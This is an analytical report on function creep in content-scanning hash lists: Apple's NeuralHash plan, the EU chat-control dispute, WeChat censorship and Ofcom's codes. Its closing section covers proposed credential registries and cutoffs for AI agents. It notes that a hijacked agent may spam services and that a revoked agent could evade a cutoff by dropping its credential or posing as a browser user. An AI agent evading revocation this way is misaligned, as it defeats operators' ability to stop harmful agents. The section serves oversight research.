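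Mistakes would matter more if companies shared information about people as well as files. The Global Network Initiative says the industry is moving quickly towards sharing other signals, including web addresses and usernames. A wrong hash can remove copies of one picture from several services, but a person whose username was listed by mistake could lose access to all of those services.

If members do judge each match separately, their decisions could help find wrong entries. GIFCT could ask members to report every match they decide not to act on, with a short reason. One rejection would prove little, because the member might simply have more lenient rules. Several members rejecting the same item as lawful news reporting would be a good reason to review the entry.

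## 2021 to 2026: scanning private devices and the fear of political use

Until 2021, companies that used shared hash lists mostly checked files on their own servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this for messages, because only the sender and recipients have the keys to read them. Client-side scanning avoids this obstacle by checking content on the user's device before it is encrypted. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies had been lobbying for it since 2018, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique by fourteen security researchers. Apple was the first company to propose a concrete design.

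### How Apple's plan would have worked

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would look for collections of known CSAM in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. Apple (2021) described the design in a review of how someone might abuse it.

Child-safety bodies such as NCMEC would send Apple their hashes. Apple would keep a hash only if at least two of these bodies, working in countries with different governments, had submitted it independently. It would then encrypt the list and build the same copy into the operating system for every user in the world.

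Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its hash with NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash, and compare it with the list. Encryption would hide the result from the phone. The phone would attach an encrypted record, which Apple called a safety voucher, to each photo, containing the result and a low-resolution copy. Apple's servers could not open any of the vouchers until the account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches on accounts below the threshold.

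Once an account passed the match threshold, Apple could open its matching vouchers but no others. A second perceptual hash would recheck the copies of the photos in those vouchers, and then Apple's staff would review them. If the reviewers saw CSAM, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC or a similar body. The phone would not hash any photos if iCloud Photos was off.

The threshold was the main protection against false accusations. Apple had compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. It assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. At that assumed rate, if false matches occurred independently, a user would need nearly six million harmless photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

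False matches are not fully independent, because people take many nearly identical photos, and when one matches falsely, others can too. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic images of adults and found no false matches. But that sample is too small to rule out a true rate as high as about six in a million, which is higher than the rate Apple assumed.

### The two-jurisdiction rule and Apple's promise

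These calculations concern accidents, but critics were more worried that a government would have other pictures added to the list. Apple had at first named only NCMEC as its source, and ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* describes the requirement for bodies in several countries as a change made after objections to the plan.

Under this rule, a government that forced its own child-safety body to list a photograph of a protest would achieve nothing unless a body in another country listed the same photograph. Even then, Apple's reviewers would see a protest instead of CSAM and would not report the user, so the government would have to corrupt them too. The drawback was that Apple would also have discarded every genuine abuse image that only one body had found.

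Apple also planned to let outside auditors confirm that the list contained only hashes supplied by the required bodies. The auditors would not have seen the images, so they could have detected tampering by Apple but not a wrong entry submitted by two bodies. Concentrix's later audit of NCMEC's list went further because its moderators looked at the files.

In its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple said it had refused government demands to weaken users' privacy before. It promised, of its system for detecting child-abuse images, that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it".

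Abelson and colleagues did not think this promise was enough. They pointed out that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store. Both cases show Apple giving way to a government in a country where it did business, though neither involved a hash list. They also asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus, which are separate jurisdictions, submitted the same hashes.

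They also described a subtler attack, in which someone alters a genuine abuse image until its hash matches that of a political photograph, then gets the altered image onto the lists. Two honest child-safety bodies could approve the image, and phones would then match the political photograph. Only the second hash and the human reviewers could then prevent the user from being reported.

The two-jurisdiction rule thus protected well against one government acting in secret, but poorly against a government that openly ordered Apple to change the rule as a condition of selling phones. Apple delayed the launch after outsiders had published attacks on NeuralHash, and later withdrew the plan, so it is unknown how the company would have responded to such an order.

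### The scope argument

*Bugs in our Pockets* makes several arguments against client-side scanning, including that criminals could evade it and hackers could exploit it. Its argument about scope, which combines technical and political claims, is the most relevant to function creep.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner looks for whatever is on the list | Technical | Perceptual hashing works the same way for any picture |
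| Outsiders can't check what is on the list | Technical and legal | Hashes do not show what they depict, and publishing the images is illegal |
| Widening the search is cheap once every device has a scanner | Technical | New entries and new software arrive with ordinary updates |
| Governments will want to widen it and can demand it | Political | Laws in the EU, Britain and Australia that can require companies to retarget existing scanning |
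| Companies will eventually comply | Political | Apple's concessions in China and Russia |

The researchers conclude that there would be "enormous pressure" to expand the scanning and that people would struggle to find a way to resist it.

The technical claims are largely correct, but "widening" covers two different changes. The first is adding a hash, which is easy to conceal but finds only copies of a picture that the authorities already have. It could identify people who had saved a particular leaflet, but it would not find a new leaflet or a private conversation about one. The second is installing different software on every phone, which the company would have to do to find those. This change would be much more powerful but also more visible, since security researchers can examine the operating system. Apple relied heavily on such examination, while Abelson and colleagues thought the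 opacity of mobile operating systems made it difficult.

Their stronger point is that democracies protect people from surveillance partly by making it expensive. They cite an average cost of $119,000 for an American wiretap in 2020, and investigators also had to satisfy a court. Adding an entry to a list that every phone already checks costs almost nothing. Court costs had similarly limited website blocking in Britain.

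The modest political prediction is that someone will ask for scanning to cover more material. The researchers expected courts to order the blocking of intimate images first, with copyright owners following, and the film studios' use of Cleanfeed makes this plausible. The prediction that nobody could resist such requests is much bolder. It has no time limit, so a system that kept its original scope for ten years would not refute it.

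Most of the argument also applies to scanning on servers, so experience with server lists is relevant but not conclusive evidence. People can keep a photograph off a server by not uploading it, but a scanner on their device could reach files they never meant to share.

Some objections do not depend on function creep. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider argue that client-side scanning would violate privacy even if the list never changed, because police normally need a warrant to search private communications. In their view, even a scan that finds nothing gives the authorities information about the person. Some alternatives to scanning also have less potential for expansion. In *Outside Looking In*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) found that user reports and analysis of metadata (information about messages, such as how often an account sends them)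 were most likely to preserve the guarantees of encryption. User reports need no secret list because they come from recipients who object to a message. But two people who willingly exchange abuse images will not report each other.

### Europol's request to cover other crimes

Events in the EU soon supported the modest prediction. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse online. According to a summary by the Council of the EU (2025), the draft would require hosting and messaging services to detect, report and remove CSAM, and to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. A new EU Centre would support this work. The proposal went beyond lists of known images from the start, because software has to interpret conversations to detect grooming.

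That July, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, met the head of the Commission's home affairs department. Journalists later obtained the minutes through a freedom-of-information request. As Fotiadis, Stavinoha and Zandonini (2023) report in *Europol Sought Unlimited Data Access in Online Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*, Europol asked for the detection technology to cover other crimes as well and suggested including them in the regulation.

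Europol also wanted everything the scanning produced, without the EU Centre filtering it first. "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement," according to minutes quoted in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*. The official reasoned that even an innocent image might contain something useful to the police one day.

These requests would expand the system in two ways. Scanners would look for more kinds of crime, and police with unfiltered access could do more with the results, including the false alarms. This could affect many people. According to Computer Weekly, a German federal agency found that 99,375 of the 205,728 reports it received from NCMEC in 2024, or 48%, were not relevant under criminal law.

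Europol would not comment on the meeting when the journalists asked. It said the Commission had rightly consulted it about the planned Centre, and that it needed relevant information to protect people from serious crime. This is a reasonable position for a police agency, which is partly why the pressure was easy to predict. An agency responsible for many kinds of crime will naturally see uses for a tool that lawmakers have justified by only one.

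Europol's influence is harder to establish. Fotiadis and colleagues see its input in a clause of the Commission's draft, under which the Centre would forward every report that was not "manifestly unfounded". The Commission had published that draft two months before the July meeting, so the requests made there cannot explain the clause, though earlier contacts might. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution*, issued in February 2025, concerns six documents exchanged between Europol and the Commission, and confirms that these exchanges were meant to inform the legislative proposal. Europol had released parts of two meeting records and withheld the other four documents, including two about the legal text. The Ombudsman found Europol's reasons inadequate and asked it to reconsider.

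Within weeks of the proposal, before any service had a duty to scan, officials asked for the system to cover other crimes. Lawmakers had not added this to the draft by October 2025, when the Council's summary still mentioned only child sexual abuse and grooming.

### Where the EU law stands

Lawmakers have disagreed mainly about whose messages services may scan. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were divided between two models. One would let services choose to scan all users' messages, and the other would require them to scan the messages of users under suspicion.

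In the meantime, companies relied on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that let them voluntarily search messages for CSAM. Parliament's vote on 26 March 2026 confirmed that the exemption would expire on 3 April. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that De Bolle expressed grave concern about losing material that investigators depended on.

The gap lasted until the summer. In July, Parliament moved to keep end-to-end encrypted chats out of the scanning rules, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). Two weeks later the EU renewed permission for voluntary scanning until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

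Negotiations on the permanent law continued, but a round on 29 September 2026 ended without a deal on scanning, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, credits public pressure and Parliament's firmness. Voluntary scanning therefore still depended on a temporary exemption more than four years after the Commission's proposal. The long dispute is evidence that such systems do not always expand once proposed. But it took place in public and concerned a law that needed Parliament's consent, whereas a list-keeper can add an entry without such consent.

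### Political use in China

China offers clearer examples of political use. In 2009, its government ordered computer makers to include a program called Green Dam on all PCs sold in the country. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues note that it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was an early form of client-side scanning, though in this case it searched for keywords rather than hashes of known pictures. Researchers analysed the program in June 2009, the year the order was to take effect, so the political purpose was probably there from the beginning. If so, Green Dam is an example of a misleading justification rather than gradual function creep.

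WeChat, the Chinese messaging app owned by Tencent, uses hashes for political censorship. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested this by sending images between accounts it controlled and checking which arrived. It found that WeChat compared the cryptographic hash of each image with a list of banned files and blocked matches immediately. A slightly altered picture has a different hash, so it could get through at first. WeChat then analysed new images for sensitive text and similarity to banned pictures, and added the hashes of those it identified to the list.

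In 2020, the group showed that people outside China were unknowingly helping to build this list. The researchers sent politically sensitive files with new hashes between accounts registered abroad, and WeChat delivered them normally. WeChat then blocked files with the same hashes for accounts registered in China.

WeChat's system shows that hash matching is useful for political censorship, which supports the technical part of the scope argument. Because the system did not grow out of a child-protection list, it is not evidence that a list of abuse images turns into a list of political ones. A government that wants political censorship and controls the company does not need to start with child protection. The scope argument matters more in countries where a child-protection list would be acceptable but an openly political one would not.

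### The comparison with malware and spam

Supporters of scanning reply that companies have long scanned for malware and spam without starting to censor. Farid makes a similar point when he compares PhotoDNA with virus checks. This is a good answer to the claim that every scanner eventually becomes a tool of repression, because people have used virus scanners and spam filters for decades and generally welcome them.

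It is a weaker answer to Abelson and colleagues, who distinguish software that protects the user from software that acts against the user. Someone who installs a virus scanner wants it to find viruses, and can replace it if it starts deleting other files. Spam filters learn partly from the messages that users mark as spam, so the people being filtered help define the target. A CSAM scanner looks for evidence against the device's owner and reports it to others. The owner can't inspect the list, and under Apple's design the phone itself could not have detected a match. If such a list grew to cover other material, the people affected would find it hard to notice or object.

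The researchers mention that even malware scanning has raised concerns, because one antivirus company was suspected of having a secret relationship with an intelligence service. They argue from this that governments would have an enormous incentive to infiltrate the bodies that maintain lists for client-side scanning.

The server-based CSAM lists are better evidence for supporters, because they also work against the user and can lead to a police investigation. Concentrix found so few wrong entries on NCMEC's list, even after more than a decade of use, that the list cannot have contained a large collection of political material. This is evidence that a narrow list can stay narrow, but it concerns one list-keeper in one country with a clear legal definition to apply. It can't be extended to a scanner whose targets a government could change by law.

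## 2021 to 2026: from voluntary sharing to legal duty

When four companies announced the terrorist-content database in 2016, European governments were threatening to legislate. The EU did so in April 2021. Its regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, lets a national authority order a hosting service to remove an item within one hour. If an authority decides that a service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the service has received two or more final removal orders in a year, the service must take measures to stop such content from spreading.

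The regulation does not make shared lists compulsory. An exposed service chooses its own measures, and the authority can't require it to use automated tools. A hash list wouldn't help much with the one-hour deadline, because the order already identifies the item. But it would help block later uploads of the same video, so a small service under pressure may decide that a shared list is the easiest way to satisfy the authority. The regulation also exempts material shared for journalism, education, art or research, but a hash doesn't indicate why someone shared the material.

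Britain, no longer in the EU, went further. Its Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to use proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal content. In *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures*, a post on his internet law blog, Smith (2025) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits general monitoring obligations on platforms, and he regards the British Act's preventive duties as exactly that kind of obligation.

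### How the British codes grew

Parliament left the details to Ofcom, which recommends specific measures in codes of practice. Ofcom submitted its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025) to the government on 16 December 2024. The codes apply to services where users share content with one another. According to Smith, they contained two measures for automatic detection, both against CSAM: one compared files with listed hashes, and the other compared links with listed web addresses. Ofcom had also consulted on keyword searches for some kinds of fraud but left them out.

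The code took effect in March 2025. On 30 June, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed hash matching for terrorism content and intimate images. It also proposed that some larger services check whether suitable technology existed to detect fraud and certain other offences, and use it if so. The consultation closed on 20 October.

Ofcom then moved the intimate-image measure ahead of the others, citing the urgent need to protect women and girls online. It confirmed the measure on 18 May 2026, less than eleven months after proposing it. It did not confirm terrorism matching until 16 November. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) sets out that day's decisions, which also included two extensions of the child-protection measures.

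| What services should detect | Ofcom's decision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM on a hash list | December 2024 | In force since March 2025 |
| Intimate images on a hash list | 18 May 2026 | In force since 30 September 2026 |
| Terrorism content on a hash list | 16 November 2026 | Before Parliament |
| CSAM on a hash list, for more kinds of service | 16 November 2026 | Before Parliament |
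| CSAM that nobody has identified before | 16 November 2026 | Before Parliament |
| A broader range of harms | None yet | Consultation planned for spring 2027 |

Either House of Parliament can block the November measures during a 40-day scrutiny period, according to the responsible minister's written statement (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the amended codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. Even without allowing for the Christmas recess, they cannot take effect before mid-January 2027.

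The measure on previously unidentified CSAM is a different kind of expansion, because the target is the same but the software has to judge an unfamiliar picture instead of recognising a copy. Farid set this task aside when he designed PhotoDNA. It also affects what may come next, because the 2027 consultation will be about "proactive technology", a term that covers such software as well as hash lists.

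### How much force a recommendation has

Ofcom recommends these measures but does not require them. A service may use others if it can show that they are equally effective, according to a UK government memorandum to Parliament on a related set of amendments. But a service that follows all the relevant measures in a code is treated as complying with the corresponding duties, so following the code gives a company more legal certainty than using its own method.

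This gives the recommendations considerable force. SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* reports that two file-sharing services, 1Fichier.com and Gofile.io, installed perceptual hash matching for CSAM after Ofcom found serious compliance concerns, and that Ofcom took no further action against them.

Ofcom began enforcing the intimate-image measure just as quickly, opening a programme on 9 September 2026, three weeks before the measure took effect. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that several services were adopting the recommended kind of system and that several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

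The day after Ofcom confirmed the terrorism measure, Baker (2026), of the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, predicted that many small services would have to comply, block the UK, or ignore fines and wait for a court to order internet providers to block them. The experience with intimate images makes blocking the UK a realistic possibility, though Ofcom gives no figures and high-risk adult sites may behave differently from ordinary file-sharing services. Baker also wrote that the measure applied to all file-sharing platforms, but the June 2025 proposal was narrower. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), Open Rights Group's briefing for people responding to the consultation, describes it as covering large services at medium or high risk and high-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size.

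### Intimate images and unverified hashes

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) apply the intimate-image measure to services where users can share pictures or videos. A high-risk service is covered if it is mainly pornographic, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly UK users, about 1% of the population. A medium-risk service is covered if it has more than seven million. The matching is limited to content that users communicate publicly.

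The best-known list for this purpose is StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL. People hash their images on their own devices and submit only the hashes. Ofcom says in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) that it aims for services to use a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII. This makes StopNCII the standard for any alternative, although Ofcom has not made its use compulsory.

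Hashes submitted this way are unverified, because nobody at the organisation that keeps the list has seen the pictures. Open Rights Group warned in October 2025 that the lack of verification created a "high risk of system being abused".

Suppose someone submits the hash of a politician's official portrait. Under the measure, a service must treat the first match with an unverified hash as a reason for suspicion and review the upload. The reviewer sees an ordinary portrait and leaves it online. The service must then take reasonable steps to have the hash removed from the database. Meta did not do this promptly in the Colombian cartoon case, where a wrong entry remained in its bank after 210 successful appeals. If every service follows the procedure, reviewers should catch this kind of political misuse at the first matching upload.

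The procedure is less reliable if the first match is a different picture that matches by accident. The reviewer would clear that picture, but this alone would not require the service to have the hash removed, because the review counts against the entry only if the two hashes match exactly. The service has then completed its compulsory review and, if it has enough confidence in the technology, may take down later matches automatically, including copies of the portrait. Changing the matching threshold would trigger a new first review, and people must still check an appropriate proportion of matches, but neither guarantees that someone will look at the portrait.

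Consent is harder to judge, because a reviewer can see that a portrait isn't an intimate picture but can't see whether the person in an intimate picture agreed to its publication. A former partner or commercial rival could submit hashes of pictures that an adult performer sells legally, and the reviewer might reasonably take the entry as a sign that she objects. First-match review therefore protects political speech much better than lawful adult content. The performers alleged this kind of sabotage involving OnlyFans and GIFCT's database but failed to prove it. Under the intimate-image rules, a saboteur wouldn't need help from an employee at a social media company, because anyone can submit a hash.

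An unverified list can still be a good idea. If StopNCII required people to send their pictures to a stranger, some victims would not use it, and hackers could target the resulting collection of intimate images. The better remedy is to let the performer win an appeal by showing that she published the picture herself, and then to remove the hash from the shared list. Ofcom counts appeals among the safeguards, and its removal duty also applies where a service has another good reason to believe that an entry is wrong. How well this works will depend on whether services pass their corrections to the list-keeper.

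The measure also requires services to review the balance between missed copies and false matches at least every six months, and to keep a written record of how they set it. These records should help Ofcom compare services, but they are not an outside audit of the list.

Under the British measure, services that use a hash list also have to contribute to it and correct it. If a provider finds intimate image abuse that is missing from a database it uses, it should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. A company that joins a voluntary list can use other members' entries without taking on these duties.

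### Why terrorism is a harder target

Intimate image abuse is a specific offence, even if consent is difficult to establish, whereas terrorism content covers many offences, some of which depend on which organisations the government has banned. GIFCT's database is the most obvious source of hashes, but its criteria differ from British law, so a match doesn't settle whether an upload is illegal. An Islamic State video in the database can still be lawful in a news report. A picture supporting a group banned only by Britain may be illegal but fall outside GIFCT's criteria.

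Updating the list of banned groups can also change what services should look for, even if Ofcom doesn't amend its codes. In 2025 the government banned Palestine Action, a protest group that damaged arms companies' property, under the Terrorism Act 2000. The High Court later ruled the ban unlawful, and the government said it would appeal. Open Rights Group's *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* (2026), a letter dated 27 February, asked Ofcom for immediate guidance because people still risked censorship or even prosecution for political speech while the appeal was pending.

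Most such speech is in words, and the proposed terrorism measure covered only visual content, so hash matching would have missed much of it. But people also express support with posters, logos and videos. If a list-keeper had added such images after the ban, it would have had to review them all after the ruling, and services that had already deleted copies might not have been able to restore them. Parliament must approve a new ban, but it decides only whether to ban the group, not whether every online service should search for the group's images.

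This is less of a concern if services use a narrow list. GIFCT's criteria would probably have kept Palestine Action's material out, since the group was not on the UN list and did not have a hate-based ideology. But a service using a narrow list would be open to the complaint that it missed content Britain considers terrorism. A legal duty therefore gives the list-keeper, or the companies using the list, a reason to follow national definitions that GIFCT's members had deliberately avoided.

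### Accredited technology

The Act also gives Ofcom a stronger power than the codes, the Technology Notice, which can require a particular service to use accredited technology to detect terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. A notice can cover public content for either purpose, but private communications only for child abuse. The power over private communications brings back the dispute over client-side scanning.

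Accreditation means Ofcom, or someone it appoints, has confirmed that the technology meets minimum accuracy standards approved by a government minister. In its 2025 annual report on these powers, Ofcom said it planned to publish its advice on the standards and its final guidance in spring 2026. It released the guidance on 8 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released guidance on technology notices* (2026).

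An accuracy standard is useful only if it covers more than the matching software, because the software can work well even when the list contains entries that don't belong there. The share of matches that are correct also depends on how rare the target material is on a given service. Meaningful accreditation would have to specify the list, the matching threshold and the kind of service, and assessors would have to repeat it as the list changed.

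Technology Notices are more intrusive than the codes but harder to expand, because Parliament named their two targets in the Act. Extending them to intimate images would require an amendment, whereas Ofcom needed none to add intimate images and terrorism to its codes.

### Is this function creep?

If function creep means expansion without a justification equal to the original one, the intimate-image measure has a good defence. Parliament had made sharing such images an offence, and the harm to victims is a reason to act independent of the case against CSAM. Demand for action also came from outside Ofcom. A Commons committee was already questioning its chief executive about the problem in January 2025 (Dawes (2025), in *Non-consensual intimate image abuse*). The Domestic Abuse Commissioner welcomed the extension of hash matching to images of adults (*DAC Response to Ofcom Additional Safety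 Measures Consultation*, 2025). Ofcom consulted for sixteen weeks and wrote rules for unverified hashes, a problem that hardly arises with CSAM lists.

The Act itself is an even stronger defence. It designates over 130 priority offences, according to Ofcom's *Legal framework, impact assessment and glossary*, and services already have duties concerning all of them. Parliament decided in 2023 that the system should cover much more than child abuse, so CSAM was only the first target of the detection measures. Unlike the Finnish police, who added a critic's website to a secret blocklist, Ofcom has announced each new category and published its reasons.

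The opposing case starts with the fact that Parliament listed the offences but left the choice of method to Ofcom. Parliament required services to deal with those offences, but it did not decide that every upload should be checked for them. Ofcom based its choice partly on what services were already doing. Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* describes automated detection as an "established industry practice". In its intimate-image decision, Ofcom noted that some providers already used hash matching for this purpose and that the evidence suggested it was effective. A supporter quoted in Ofcom's September 2026 press release added that the infrastructure was "already in place and ready for platforms to use".

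These points about feasibility are sensible, and a regulator should consider them, but the same reasoning becomes easier to use each time a system is extended. The film studios benefited from it in 2011, when BT had already paid for Cleanfeed. Companies that adopt a tool voluntarily provide evidence that others can adopt it too, and once a code requires the tool, searching for another category costs even less.

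Parliamentary scrutiny has also been a weaker check than it sounds. Either House can reject a draft code but can't amend it, and the draft goes through if neither House acts. Ministers made selective rejection harder still by presenting the November measures together. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), the government's page for the drafts, lists a single set of amendments to the existing code for user-to-user services, so members who want to stop terrorism matching would also have to reject the wider use of CSAM matching. The intimate-image measure, by contrast, went to Parliament without the terrorism measure. The June draft left ICU C13, the number Ofcom had given to terrorism matching in its consultation, "intentionally blank".

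Political pressure over the Online Safety Act has come from both directions, but not equally. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) records complaints that the Act leads services to remove too much and discourages small, low-risk forums. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is too slow and cautious, and parliamentarians have accused it of failing to meet their expectations. Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it must consult, gather evidence and consider human rights law, which takes time, but it promised to find ways to work faster. Parliament mostly criticises Ofcom for doing too little, so it is unlikely to reject an Ofcom code for going too far.

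Still, Ofcom has not accepted every extension. It dropped keyword searches for fraud in 2024. Its November 2026 decisions recommended new detection technology for CSAM but left a wider range of harms to another consultation. These delays suggest that having to produce evidence has some effect, at least where the technology is less mature than hash matching.

On balance, the intimate-image measure expands hash matching openly and has its own justification. The terrorism measure has gone through the same procedure, but its justification is weaker because hashes suit terrorist content less well and the legal definition can change after Parliament has approved the code. The charge of function creep is more convincing against the sequence as a whole than against either measure alone, since Ofcom has consulted the public on particular additions without having to propose a limit on the total. The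 spring 2027 consultation would be a good time to propose one, for example by ruling out automatic matching for offences that depend mainly on who posted something and why.

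## 2024 to 2026: proposals and powers to cut off AI agents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have built a shared cutoff for AI agents that works like a hash list, with many services acting on one body's decision. But researchers have been describing the parts of such a system since 2024, and companies have built some of them for online payments. The US government has also used two older powers to keep customers from using one company's models.

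### How a cutoff would work

Suppose a person uses an agent to book travel. An issuer, which could be the company that runs the agent or a separate registry, first gives the agent a credential, a small file that lists the agent's identifier, who is responsible for it, what it may do and when the credential expires. The issuer signs the file with a secret cryptographic key, so nobody else can produce the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key.

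When the agent contacts an airline's website, the website checks the credential's signature and expiry date. It also makes the agent prove that it holds a second secret key linked to the credential, to stop an impostor from using a copy. Finally, it checks whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

If the agent later starts attacking websites, the issuer marks its credential as revoked. The airline, a bank and an email provider that rely on the same registry will then refuse the agent the next time they check, even if none of them has seen an attack.

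The delay in cutting off a revoked agent depends on how often services check its credential with the registry. If a service accepts a credential for an hour between checks, a revoked agent can continue there for up to an hour, or half an hour on average. Checking every request would remove this delay, but the registry could then record which services each agent uses, and a fault at the registry could stop every agent.

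The issuer also has to decide how much to revoke. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests an identifier with two parts, one for the AI system and one for the instance, which is roughly a single chat session or running agent. Blocking the instance would stop one agent, while blocking the system would stop every agent that runs on it, including those doing harmless work for other people.

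Revoking an agent's credential works only if services also refuse agents that have none, because a revoked agent could stop presenting its own. Many agents use websites as a person would, such as through a browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and points out that outside services can't see it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended that services continue to admit agents without IDs, though services could limit how many requests those agents make. They were also concerned that strict requirements could lock out people who run their own models. Under that rule, a cutoff would slow an agent down without stopping it.

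A developer can stop its own model without a registry, by closing the customer's account or shutting down the agent on its servers. This is quicker and more complete than revoking a credential, but it doesn't work if the agent runs on a downloaded model that the developer no longer controls. A government can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this affects all the model's users, whatever they do with it. A shared cutoff could stop one agent without stopping the others, even if it ran on a downloaded model, as long as the services it needed required credentials.

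### Who could revoke, and on what grounds

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that recommends films and products across many websites. It malfunctions, or someone hijacks it, and it begins to spam forums and overload services. Each service blocks the agent and uses its ID to notify the deployer, the company that runs it. After several reports about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut the agent down. No central body makes the decision, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the scheme fails if the deployer ignores the reports. Their other examples include scam calls and large financial transactions.

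*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates containing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. The paper leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate. It gives the example of a claim about future behaviour that becomes outdated as the agent continues to operate. This would justify revoking the certificate even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The paper also proposes separate channels for agents, so that a service could shut out all agents during an emergency while people continued to use it.

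Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the companies they certify. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. An agent registry could have the same problem if it were paid by the companies whose agents it was supposed to cut off.

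Other researchers base their proposals on the user's permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. The person who granted a permission would be the obvious one to withdraw it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent, which would let a service refuse the agent without locking out the user.

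*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) comes closest to proposing a shared cutoff. It includes a global layer for "consistent revocation across heterogeneous agent communication protocols", so one decision could take effect across systems that use different protocols. Its stated aims are trust, accountability and security, and the grounds for revocation would depend on the policies the layer enforced.

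*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes almost the opposite. The Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, describes a registry modelled on the domain name system. It would link an agent's identity to a security chip where possible, so creating a thousand chip-linked identities would require a thousand devices. Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". It could disable a lost device or a name with unpaid fees, but it could never revoke the identity itself.

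Under his design, each service would decide for itself whether to admit an agent. But the agent's reputation would follow its identity permanently, so many services could still refuse it because of the same bad report. The registry would not itself cut off any agent, although whoever kept the most widely used reputation scores would have considerable power. The draft was a work in progress, and this version was due to expire on 24 November 2026.

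Finding an agent's owner may not require registering every agent in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing distinctive text, called a canary, in material that the agent processes. The AI vendor can then search its own systems for the canary and identify the account, which it could then close. Identification worked almost perfectly in tests when nobody was trying to evade it, and a version that survives paraphrasing held up against attacks. The method needs a cooperative vendor, which may not exist if the agent runs on a downloaded model.

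Companies have made the most progress with payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which links a user's authorisation to a specific transaction; a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe; and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which identifies agents to merchants. *Provable Authority* itself proposes credentials that an agent can use only once, after a fresh check of its authority. With such short-lived credentials, stopping an agent would mostly mean refusing to issue it another.

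*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature. A registry can distribute a cutoff decision within seconds, but someone first has to establish that the agent's behaviour warrants it.

### Government standards work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It aimed to help agents work with different systems and to address identity and security problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). That month, NIST also published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they may access.

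In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They consider applying existing standards, including one for updating and revoking identities across several systems. Their stated purpose is to help organisations benefit from agents while managing cybersecurity risks. The project would at first cover only agents inside organisations. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones a shared cutoff would most need to reach. They say later versions could cover public-facing agents.

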